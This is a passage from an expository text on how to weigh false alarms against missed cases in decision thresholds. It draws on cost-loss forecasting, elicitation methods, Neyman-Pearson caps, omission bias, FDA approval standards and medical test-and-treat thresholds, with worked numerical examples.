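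The best threshold also moves when users are less intolerant than this. Roulston and Smith also let q equal t raised to a power, where a smaller power means more patience with false alarms. With a power of 0.2, users heed about 40% of warnings at a threshold of 1% and about 79% at a threshold of 30%. If C/L is 0.01, the best threshold is then about 30% instead of 1%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half. The gain is below 5% when users are very intolerant and forecasts are rarely confident, because users then act only on warnings that are almost never issued.

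All of these numbers come from assumed curves, and Roulston and Smith say that the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. But an analyst who can estimate the effect should include it in the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 directly and makes users two percentage points more likely to ignore the next genuine warning, and ignoring that warning costs 100, the full cost of the false alarm is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3. The cost may also rise with each repetition. In the payment office, a customer whose payment is wrongly refused once may phone to complain, but may close the account after the third refusal.

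### Asking people

Some consequences have no market price, and an analyst may have to ask people how bad they are. The simplest way is a *trade-off question*, such as "How many needless stops would you accept to prevent one wrong payment?" If a manager would accept at most 20, w is 20.

A *standard gamble* gets at the same number through risk. The manager chooses between a certain false refusal and a gamble that ends either in a false execution, with probability q, or in a correct decision. The interviewer changes q until the manager has no preference. If that happens at 5%, a certain false refusal is as bad as a 5% chance of a false execution, so w is 1/0.05, or 20. (If the manager thinks a false refusal is the worse error, the two swap places.)

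In *swing weighting*, the manager compares whole improvements. Suppose the worst plausible result is 10 wrong payments and 90 needless stops per 1,000 requests. The manager decides whether eliminating the 10 wrong payments or the 90 needless stops matters more, and gives that improvement 100 points. The other gets points in proportion. If the wrong payments get 100 and the needless stops get 45, each wrong payment is worth 10 points and each needless stop half a point, so w is again 20. An analyst who forgot to divide by the number of errors would calculate w as 100/45, or about 2.2.

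People's answers often depend on how the question is asked, so a manager may not give the same ratio each time. Ugarov and colleagues cite work by Howard and Salkeld on bowel cancer screening, in which the way a test's accuracy was presented strongly affected people's choices. They also cite Filippin and Crosetto's review of 54 papers that used a common task in which people choose between pairs of lotteries. A standard gamble relies on the same kind of choice. Of the more than 6,300 people in the review, 17.1% switched back and forth between the safer and the riskier option in a way that no fixed attitude to risk would explain.

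Ugarov and colleagues' own experiment tested whether people have the more basic ability to apply costs they have just been told. They recruited 207 people, mostly students, in two waves in 2021 and 2025 and gave each a starting balance of $25. Each round had a known chance of drawing a black ball, which would cost the subject $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. Needless protection therefore cost $5, and going unprotected when the ball was black cost $15 more than protecting. That sets w at 1/3, and a subject who cared only about average winnings should have protected when the chance of a black ball was above 25%.

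In the simplest task, where subjects knew only this chance, about 30% protected at one probability but not at a higher one. Most of these subjects were inconsistent by only one step, which suggests inattention more than confusion.

The main task asked how much they would pay, up to $5, for a hint about the colour of the ball. Subjects knew how often the hint would give a false alarm and how often it would miss a black ball. How much each of these rates matters depends on the chance of a black ball:

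| Chance of a black ball | Value lost per unit of false-alarm rate | Value lost per unit of miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 | 0.1 × $15 = $1.50 |
| 50% | 0.5 × $5 = $2.50 | 0.5 × $15 = $7.50 |

When black balls are rare, the false-alarm rate should affect the price subjects offer for a hint three times as much as the miss rate, and when black balls make up half of the draws, it should be the other way round. But subjects' offers depended almost equally on the two rates, whatever the chance of a black ball. When that chance was 10% or 20%, they overpaid by an average of $0.61 for hints that gave false alarms but never missed.

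Ugarov and colleagues think that many subjects did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Their best evidence comes from how people used the hints. Each hint came from a "gremlin" picked at random from a group whose make-up the subject could see. Some gremlins were honest, some always said black, and some always said white. If a group contains only honest gremlins and ones that always say black, a hint of "white" must come from an honest one, so buying protection wastes $5. Yet 28% of subjects bought it in this situation, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest. When subjects were asked afterwards to explain their choices, 70 of 206 mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. The researchers tested other explanations, including attitudes to risk and anchoring on earlier rounds, and found that none accounted for the whole pattern. They allow that a distorted sense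 of probability may play a part when black balls are rare.

The experimenters fixed the costs here, so the results don't measure how bad people think real errors are. The stakes were also small and the setting artificial. But the results suggest that when people are asked to weigh error *rates*, their answers may mix a view about harm with a mistake about how often each error will happen. It is safer to ask about numbers of cases. The payment office could ask its managers whether, out of 1,000 requests, they would turn away 70 more genuine ones to stop 7 more fraudulent ones. Ugarov and colleagues cite studies in which medical professionals made better decisions when they saw test results as expected frequencies. Asking in two or three different ways also helps, because the spread of the answers gives some idea of how uncertain the ratio is.

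### Working back from existing practice

If a decision-maker already uses a threshold t, the formula from the previous section rearranges to w = t/(1 − t). A bank that releases payments only when they are at least 98% likely to be genuine is acting as if one fraudulent payment were as bad as 49 blocked ones. This method avoids hypothetical questions and reflects what people do under real pressure.

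Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, uses signal detection theory, a model of how people pick out real events from noise, to infer the weights from a threshold on the strength of the evidence. He divides the threshold in use by the one that would minimise the total number of errors. The result is the implied weight of one error against the other, which he calls a *benefits-harms ratio*. In the payment office, nine requests in ten are genuine, so the office would minimise errors by paying unless the evidence favours fraud by more than 9 to 1. This is the same as requiring a strength of at least 1/9 in favour of "genuine". If the office requires about 2.2, the implied ratio is 2.2 divided by 1/9, or about 20.

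Herzog applied the method to decision thresholds reported for 28 emergency physicians in an earlier study of trauma triage. Across the middle 90% of physicians, the ratio of the weight on a missed injury to the weight on a false alarm ranged from 16 to 45, an almost threefold difference depending on the doctor. The source is a conference abstract about a small group, but if the variation is real, it would be hard to defend as policy.

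The implied ratio describes a practice without justifying it, because every threshold is the right one for some ratio. If an office worked out its weight from its current threshold and then checked the threshold against that weight, the threshold would always pass. The calculation also assumes that the decision-maker chose the threshold by weighing the two errors. The threshold may instead come from habit, fear of being sued, a shortage of staff, or a software default of 50%.

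Even a carefully chosen threshold can give a misleading weight. Roulston and Smith note that the Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather at a threshold of 60%. Forecasters more likely chose this threshold to keep the public listening than because they thought false warnings were worse than missed storms, which is what it implies when converted directly to a weight (w = 1.5). A low C/L is also consistent with a 60% threshold if false alarms make users stop responding to warnings, and the threshold alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

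Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. In Ugarov and colleagues' experiment, 29% of the subjects started buying protection when the chance of a black ball was only 5% to 15%. Someone who starts at 10% seems to have a w of 1/9, although the stakes fixed it at 1/3. The inferred w is also wrong if the decision-maker's probabilities are wrong. If patients whom a doctor puts at 10% actually have a 20% chance of being ill, the doctor's 10% threshold corresponds to a w of 1/4.

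Implied ratios are more useful for starting a discussion, and Herzog suggests giving them to decision-makers as feedback. A manager who learns that the office has been treating one fraud as being as bad as 49 blocked customers may find this about right or may be appalled. Either reaction is better evidence about the weight than the threshold was.

### Capping one error

Many organisations would rather not assign a weight to the worse error. They can instead set a maximum rate for it and, among the rules within that limit, choose the one that makes the fewest errors of the other kind. This is the *Neyman-Pearson* approach. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) relates it to ordinary hypothesis testing, in which a researcher fixes a significance level, such as 5%, and looks for the test that misses the fewest real effects.

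Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, explain the appeal of capping one error rate. They write that users in most applications cannot turn the two errors into real-world costs, and they consider it ethically impossible to assign a cost to misdiagnosing a cancer patient as healthy. They found that researchers often pick the costs arbitrarily, or adjust them until one error rate falls below a target, which amounts to using a cap.

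A cap still implies a cost ratio. Suppose the payment office decides to pay at most 3% of unwarranted requests, and the best rule within that limit blocks 10% of warranted ones. Suppose also that relaxing the cap to 4% would reduce the blocked share to 8%. With 900 warranted requests and 100 unwarranted ones, the office would then make one more wrong payment and block 18 fewer warranted requests. By keeping the cap at 3%, it treats a wrong payment as at least 18 times as bad as a needless block. This is the ratio *at the margin*, and it depends on where the cap is. If tightening the cap from 3% to 2% would raise the blocked share from 10% to 14%, the office would block 36 more warranted requests to prevent one wrong payment.

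The implied ratio also changes with the base rate, as it does for any fixed weights on error rates. In the wave of fraud, with 2,000 unwarranted requests and 900 warranted ones, relaxing the cap from 3% to 4% would add 20 wrong payments and prevent 18 needless blocks, so the same cap implies a ratio of only 0.9.

Tian and Feng (2021) derive the general formula in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*. An optimiser enforces a cap by adding a penalty to the capped error rate. The penalty is the rate at which the other error rate would fall if the cap were loosened slightly. It serves as the weight on the capped error rate, and the other error rate has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the share of cases in which that error can occur gives the implied cost per case. In the office's example, the penalty is 2 (two points fewer blocked for one point more paid),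 so the cost ratio is (2/0.1) ÷ (1/0.9) = 18. If there are more than two kinds of case and the office caps several errors at once, there may be no rule that satisfies all the caps.

A cap has other drawbacks. A 3% cap rules out a rate of 3.1% but treats 3% and 1% as equally good, though few people would value the errors that way. A cap is also easy to exceed by accident. Li and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying several cost weights and keeping one that brings the worse error rate below 10% on held-out data. They ran 200 simulations for each of twelve combinations of learning method and data. The true error rate never exceeded 10% in three combinations, but in the other nine it exceeded 10% in 19.5% to 82.5% of runs. A rule that only just passes on a limited sample has often passed by luck, so it needs a safety margin.

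Caps make most sense when the limit has an independent basis, such as a law or a contract. If the limit is an arbitrary round number, the office should at least calculate the ratio of weights it implies and recalculate it when the caseload changes.

### When the people affected disagree

All of these methods can give different ratios for different people. A customer waiting for rent money will mind a blocked payment more than the bank's insurer will, and patients may want different thresholds than their doctors would choose.

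When people disagree about the ratio, the average of their answers depends on which error the analyst puts in the numerator. Suppose one person thinks a false execution is four times as bad as a false refusal, and another thinks the opposite. Their values of w are 4 and 1/4, which average 2.125, so false executions look worse. With the ratio inverted, the average is still 2.125, but false refusals look worse. Averaging the thresholds, 80% and 20%, gives 50%, and so does taking the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1. Both methods treat the errors symmetrically, but they can give different results. For ratios of 1 and 99, the average threshold is 74.5%, while the geometric mean gives a threshold of about 91%.

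The median avoids the problem because, with an odd number of people, the middle ratio and the middle threshold belong to the same person, whichever way the ratio is written. One extreme answer also has little effect on it. If the probabilities are calibrated, the median threshold would win a majority vote against any other, because each person's expected cost keeps rising as the threshold moves away from their own. But a majority can outvote the people who suffer most from one of the errors. A hundred customers who have never had a payment blocked may care little about false refusals, and the median would reflect their view even if five others lost their homes because of blocked payments.

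Adding up people's costs instead of their ratios takes the size of the harm into account. If a false execution costs one person 40 and another 1, while a false refusal costs them 10 and 4, the totals are 41 and 14 and the combined ratio is about 2.9. This requires a common scale for different people's losses, which brings back the difficulty of valuing consequences. Money is an especially poor scale because a $100 loss is a nuisance to one customer and a disaster to another. Whether harm done should count for more than benefit missed is a moral question that no way of combining the answers settles.

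Users' different cost ratios don't always have to be combined into one. Richardson, in *Predictability and Economic Value*, uses the cost-loss model to examine how the benefit of the same forecast varies between users. A forecaster who publishes only "frost" or "no frost" has in effect picked one ratio for all of them. Roulston and Smith therefore want forecasters to publish probabilities and let users apply their own costs, unless the forecasters are prepared to state and defend their assumptions about those users. The payment office could similarly let each customer choose how strict its checks should be, at least where the customer would bear the loss from either error. An authority salting a shared road can't do this because its decision applies to every driver who uses the road.

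## Whether harm done should count for more than benefit missed

All the methods above measure how bad the results of an error are. But suppose a false execution and a false refusal leave people equally badly off. Some would still set w above 1 because the decider causes the loss in a false execution but only fails to prevent it in a false refusal, and they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The other usual reasons are that some actions cannot be undone and that, under a long-standing legal principle, freeing the guilty is better than punishing the innocent. Raising w from 1 to 3 moves the action threshold from 50% to 75%.

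### Causing a loss and failing to prevent it

Two polio vaccines provide a real example of equal losses from harm done and benefit missed. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, describe the Sabin vaccine as safer overall, although it occasionally causes polio, while the Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent it. A child who catches polio loses as much either way. Yet courts had held the Sabin vaccine's producer liable for the cases it caused, and nobody had sued the producer of the Salk vaccine.

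Even when the losses are equal, w should be above 1 if two premises are true. The first is that the duty not to cause a loss is stronger than the duty to prevent an equal loss. The second is that a false execution causes a loss, while a false refusal only allows one.

Ritov and Baron reject the idea of a stronger duty not to cause harm. They accept that harmful acts are usually worse than harmful omissions, but only because other things usually differ. People who fail to help often don't know about the danger, while people who do harm are more likely to know and intend it. These differences disappear when someone knows the consequences of both options and has to choose one. Ritov and Baron add that defenders of the distinction rely on intuitions about cases, even though the reliability of those intuitions is what is in dispute.

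Someone who thinks harm done counts for more can reply that the rival view, that equal losses always count equally, also relies on intuition. Knowing the outcomes doesn't always remove the difference, either. Most people think a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, even if the surgeon is certain of every result.

This reply is weaker when an institution sets a policy for thousands of people. Suppose a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine would prevent it but kill 5 in 10,000 through side effects. If nobody can tell which children are at risk, vaccination halves every child's chance of dying. In a similar example, Ritov and Baron argue that refusing to act goes against the wishes of everyone affected. If a health department counted a death from the vaccine as three times as bad as a death from the disease, it would count the 5 vaccine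 deaths as 15, more than the 10 from the disease, and reject the vaccine. Among a million children, 1,000 would then die instead of 500.

The argument depends on people facing roughly the same risks beforehand. If the side effects killed only children with a known heart condition, those children could fairly complain that the policy sacrificed them for others. Parents could also object to a compulsory programme because they never agreed to it. Both objections are serious, but they concern who bears the risk and who consented. The department can respond with exemptions or a voluntary programme, which would lead to fewer deaths than counting every vaccine death three times.

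Also, an institution that refuses a request probably does more than allow a loss. A payment office that blocks a genuine payment stops a customer from using her own money, and a regulator that rejects a drug forbids its sale to patients who want it. If the customer then loses her flat, the office helped cause that. For gatekeepers like these, the distinction between doing and allowing gives no clear reason to favour refusal.

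### Actions that cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development would be permanent and its benefits uncertain. If people will know more later, developing now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that this counts against developing now, even for someone who is neutral about risk.

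For example, suppose a dam has a 60% chance of a net gain of 10 and a 40% chance of a net loss of 10. Building it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting a year costs 1 but reveals which result to expect, so the builder can build only if the dam is worthwhile. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. This advantage depends on learning something during the year, not just on the dam being permanent. If the year brought no new information, waiting would be worth 2 − 1 = 1, and it would be better to build now.

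So the argument requires that the action is permanent, that refusing keeps it available, and that the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime. But refusals can be permanent too. A patient with a fast-growing cancer may die before the next trial reports its results, and a company may abandon a drug after a rejection. In the dam example, waiting is better only if the loss from delay is less than 4, and for a dying patient the equivalent loss may be much higher.

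Irreversibility therefore supports whichever option keeps more choices open, which isn't always refusal. It is often a reason to defer rather than to raise w. An analyst who does include it in w should add the lost option to the cost of whichever error eliminates it, and should avoid counting permanence twice, since any sensible estimate of the cost of a death already reflects that death is permanent.

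### What Blackstone's ratio states

In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we treat convicting as the action, a wrongful conviction is a false execution and a wrongful acquittal is a false refusal, so the saying implies that w is at least 10. A court that set w at exactly 10 would convict only if the probability of guilt was above 90.9%.

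The saying is best read as a cost ratio, which can be very different from the ratio of error counts. It is easy to misread as a target of ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people, 900 with a 98% probability of guilt each and 100 with an 80% probability each. With w at 10, the court convicts the 900, including 18 innocent people, and acquits the 100, including 80 guilty ones, which is 4.4 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If each group had 500 defendants, the court would convict 10 innocent people and acquit 400 guilty ones, a ratio of 40 with the same w.

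A court that decides at random can also meet the target of freeing ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. If 1,000 guilty and 100 innocent people come to trial and the judge tosses a coin for each, the court will on average free 500 guilty people and convict 50 innocent ones. The counts alone therefore don't show what weights a court uses.

Another weakness of Blackstone's ratio as support for counting harm done more heavily is that the two losses it compares are unequal. A wrongful conviction punishes an innocent person and often leaves the real offender free. Someone who cares only about the size of losses could therefore accept a ratio of 10. The right ratio also depends on the sentence, as Neyman and Pearson recognised, so a ratio suited to hanging may be far too high for a parking fine.

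### Omission bias

*Omission bias* is the tendency to prefer harmful omissions to equally or less harmful acts. In their first experiment, Ritov and Baron told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but can itself kill. They asked for the highest risk of death from the vaccine that the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Someone who counted all deaths equally could accept 9 in 10,000, but only 9% of the students gave an answer of 9 or 10. Another 57% answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate no risk. A fivefold increase in the vaccine's price hardly changed the answers, so the students weren't simply trying to save money.

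The answers did change when the students had to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. In that case 47% accepted the maximum risk, although the net number of lives saved at each level of risk was the same as before. Killing children who would otherwise have lived seems to have troubled many students.

A second experiment, with 28 students, included a closer match to the two polio vaccines. Ritov and Baron excluded four students who had misunderstood the task. The disease killed 10 in 10,000. The remaining students would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine's side effects killed up to 5.5 in 10,000 on average, which implies that they considered a death from side effects about 1.8 times as bad as a death from the disease. If the vaccine caused no deaths but sometimes failed to work, they accepted up to 7.1 deaths in 10,000 on average.

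The students also said whether they would support a law requiring vaccination. Their average limit was 5.8, not significantly different from the 5.5 for their own child. So they still made the distinction when thinking about a whole population, even though the argument from equal prior risk is strongest there. However, the group was too small to rule out a modest difference, and answering both versions may have encouraged students to be consistent.

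Calling the students' preference a bias assumes that equal losses should count equally, so these results don't prove that the students were wrong. Better evidence against relying on such intuitions comes from another version of the question. Ritov and Baron told the students that all deaths from the vaccine would occur in a susceptible group of 100 in every 10,000 children, but that no test was available to identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, yet the average limit for their own child fell from 5.5 to 4.4. Telling them about a similar risk group for the flu had no significant effect. Because mentioning an unavailable test increased the students' reluctance to vaccinate, that reluctance is a poor guide to how bad an error is.

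The size of the preference also varied widely with the question. In the fourth experiment, 40 people gave their own figure for how many children would have to die of flu before they would vaccinate. If the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584, a ratio of 258. If it killed 1,000, the average answer was 10,693, a ratio of about 11. A few very large answers can dominate an average, so 258 may not be typical. But a ratio that ranges from 1.8 to 258 among similar people does not provide a basis for choosing w.

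It is also unclear how common the preference is. Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% in the first experiment who set their limit at 8 or below. All of these subjects were answering hypothetical questions. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) examined parents' real decisions about the whooping cough vaccine by sending surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles on both sides of the issue. These readers may have held stronger views than most parents. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether such decisions involve an "omission" or a "bias" at all. Parents might, for instance, expect to feel more regret if the vaccine harmed their child than if the disease did. Ritov and Baron reply that acting on this regret is selfish,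 because the decider feels it, not the person who dies.

*Loss aversion* does not provide another explanation when every outcome is a cost. It is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, by a factor of 2.25 in a standard estimate, and is part of prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose under risk. *The Effect of Decentralized Behavioral Decision Making on System-Level Risk* (Kaivanto, 2014) applies prospect theory to people who have to tell genuine emails from malicious ones. It finds that loss aversion does not affect how suspicious an email must be before they treat it as malicious. Every outcome in the model is a cost, so the factor of 2.25 applies to all of them and cancels out.

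People in the model become less sensitive to each additional loss as losses grow, and this makes them less careful. In Kaivanto's example, falling for a malicious email costs 20, correctly reporting one costs 0.5, and wrongly reporting a genuine one costs 0.25. Trusting a malicious email is a false execution, so w is (20 − 0.5)/0.25, or 78. Prospect theory raises each cost to the power of 0.88, which reduces the ratio to about 45. With a simplified treatment of how people weigh probabilities, users tolerate a 2.2% chance that an email is malicious, instead of 1.3%. Kaivanto calls the users' cut-off "more conservative" because it flags fewer emails, but it also lets more attacks through.

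Loss aversion favours refusal only if people see a false execution as a loss and a false refusal as a missed gain. Ritov and Baron think loss aversion plays a small part in omission bias. But it cannot justify a weight, because the same outcome can be described either way. A patient who dies for lack of a drug has lost her life, but she has also missed a cure.

### Drug approval

Drug regulators face this asymmetry all the time. Doctors can identify patients injured by a drug that regulators approved, and those patients may sue, but the patients a rejected drug would have saved usually never find out. Manufacturers face similar pressure. Ritov and Baron report that in 1987 the only American maker of the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine set aside 70% of the vaccine's price for legal claims. The vaccine caused serious permanent injury in 1 of 310,000 doses, far less damage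 than whooping cough alone had once done to infants.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to replace this pressure with explicit costs in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, a paper on the US Food and Drug Administration. Under a conventional standard, a trial has a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug. They calculated that the best error rate would be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

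The method is easiest to follow in Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), a working paper with the same title. It measures a disease's severity by adding deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. This severity is the cost per patient of rejecting an effective drug. The cost of approving an ineffective drug is 0.07 for every disease, calculated the same way from data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The model also counts harm to patients during the trial and the delay from a bigger trial. Assuming that half of all candidate drugs work, it then finds the trial size and approval standard with the lowest expected cost.

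| Disease | Severity | w | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 0.16 | 14.6% | 98.7% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

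The w column is 0.07 divided by the severity. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving an ineffective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease the conventional standard would suit. A test that passes 2.5% of ineffective drugs and 90% of effective ones would be optimal for a mild and rare disease, with a severity of 0.02 (a w of about 3.5) and about 17,500 patients.

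The 2.5% is the share of ineffective drugs that pass. Pharmalot's *Why the FDA should take more chances on riskier drugs*, a newspaper column, wrongly describes it as the highest acceptable chance that an approved drug doesn't work. If half of the candidates work, the pancreatic cancer standard approves 27.9 ineffective drugs for every 98.8 effective ones, so about 22% of the approved drugs are ineffective.

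Pharmalot also quotes an unnamed FDA official who called the analysis "overly simplistic" and pointed to the agency's existing programmes for life-threatening diseases. The comparison with a single standard is also questionable because, according to a reviewer in The Cancer Letter, no law or regulation requires a particular statistical threshold, and the FDA has approved drugs with a false positive rate of 1 in 10.

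More important objections concern the model's inputs, such as the assumption that half of all candidates work. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that ignoring better information could be unethical when patients are dying. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best error rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. A regulator could instead base the starting probability on earlier trials. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the FDA's description of such a probability as information from before the study rather than a subjective belief.

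The model also treats the whole severity of the disease as the cost of rejecting an effective drug. But the effective drug in the model improves patients' results by only an eighth of a standard deviation, which is unlikely to remove the whole burden of pancreatic cancer. Using Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula, it is possible to see how much these assumptions matter while keeping their trial of 1,027 patients per group:

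| Assumption for pancreatic cancer | Best error rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 27.9% |
| One candidate in ten works | about 9% |
| An effective drug removes a tenth of the burden | about 8% |
| Both of these | about 1.5% |

Either change alone leaves the best error rate well above 2.5%, but the two together bring it below that. The values of one in ten are only illustrations, and a full analysis would choose a new trial size. Even so, the case for a much looser standard depends on facts about drugs as well as on the weights.

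A looser standard may also change which drugs companies submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a $10 million trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and companies test them all, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective. With the same trial cost, testing a drug known to be ineffective is profitable on average when approval is worth more than $400 million if the trial passes 2.5% of ineffective drugs, or more than about $36 million if it passes 27.9%.

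Strict standards affect submissions too. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies' decisions about whether to run a trial and how many patients to include. If the standard is too strict, companies with effective drugs may not apply, especially when the drug would earn little, as with treatments for rare diseases. Hossain and colleagues count these drugs as false refusals, although the regulator never sees them. They found that a threshold of 0.05 fitted median revenues well in three drug categories. Because of both effects, a regulator cannot choose w and then treat the mix of applications as fixed.

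### Who may set the weights

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid setting weights. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, a scientist should demand much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

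Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. His reason was that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. A batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and no single standard for accepting that it is safe would suit both. In the terms used here, the scientist would report p and leave the choice of w to the user.

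Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who states a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 80% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about that 80%.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more practical reason why the division of labour is incomplete. She examines studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists checked slides of rat livers for tumours. Experts looking at the same slides reported different numbers. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and calling it harmless carries the opposite risk. The scientist makes this choice before there is any probability to report. Publishing the number of borderline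 slides and the results under both readings would help, but a study involves too many such choices for scientists to pass them all on.

So experts have some influence over the weights even when they try to leave them to others. Neither that influence nor the job of making the decision gives someone authority over the final trade-off. A bank that has to refund fraud but pays nothing when it blocks a genuine payment has a reason to set w too high. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat decision-makers as agents of the public who may serve themselves instead. They propose that if an automated system makes far more errors of one kind than the other, its operator should have to disclose more about it unless the operator can justify the imbalance. A sound cost ratio can also produce lopsided errors, so an imbalance is a reason to ask questions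 but doesn't prove self-interest.

For drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives, possibly joined by caregivers, doctors, companies and regulators, estimate the costs of both errors. The board would only advise FDA officials, partly to stop any one group from gaming the process. Its members would still have to speak for people who cannot attend, including future patients who don't yet know they will need the drug.

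## How medicine sets thresholds for testing and treating

A drug regulator makes one decision for everyone who might take a drug. Doctors face the same two errors one patient at a time, and they often have to start treatment before they know what is wrong. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a rule for this situation in *Therapeutic Decision Making*. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

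H/(H + B).

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that the benefit B is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it, and the harm H is how much worse a healthy patient does with it. B is therefore the cost of a false refusal, H is the cost of a false execution, and w is H/B. Pauker and Kassirer's rule is the action threshold w/(1 + w) in medical terms. If B is 9 and H is 1, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%.

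*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving it to someone with a suspicious lung lesion.

### Adding an imperfect test

The 1975 rule applies when the doctor has no further test to order. The earlier rule for deferral doesn't fit most medical tests either, because a test can give the wrong answer or hurt the patient. Pauker and Kassirer addressed both problems in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980).

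Let Se be the test's sensitivity, Sp its specificity, and T the cost of the test itself, including any risk to the patient. The doctor now has three options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | pB |
| Treat without testing | (1 − p)H |
| Test, and treat if the result is positive | p(1 − Se)B + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H + T |

The last row adds up the sick patients whom the test misses, the healthy patients whom it wrongly sends for treatment, and the cost of the test. Testing is better than doing nothing when

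p(1 − Se)B + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H + T < pB.

Subtracting p(1 − Se)B from both sides leaves p × Se × B on the right. Collecting the terms that contain p then gives the lower threshold:

p > [(1 − Sp)H + T] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B].

The same steps show that treating at once is better than testing when

p > [Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B].

Suppose that B is 9, H is 1, the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.8 and the test itself adds a loss of 0.05. The expected loss is then 9p for doing nothing, 1 − p for treating and 0.7p + 0.25 for testing. The lower threshold is 0.25/8.3, or about 3%, and the upper one is 0.75/1.7, or about 44%.

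| Probability of disease | Do nothing | Test | Treat | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.99 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 | Test |
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.39 | 0.80 | Test |
| 60% | 5.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 | Treat |

A test is useful only if its result could change what the doctor does. If this test were free, the two thresholds would be 2.4% and 47.1%. Below 2.4%, even a positive result would leave the patient's probability of disease under 10%, the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Above 47.1%, even a negative result would leave it over 10%.

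The cost of the test narrows this range at both ends. If it were above 0.63, testing would not be worthwhile for anyone. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas without a test cost, but warn that an invasive or scarce test may not be worthwhile for patients just above the lower threshold.

The model also shows how easily an observer can infer the wrong weights from a doctor's behaviour. With these numbers, a doctor who follows the model treats without testing only when the probability of disease is above 44%. An observer who converted 44% into a cost ratio would get a w of 0.79 and conclude that the doctor considers needless treatment almost as bad as a missed disease. The doctor's actual w is 1/9, and the threshold is high because a test is available.

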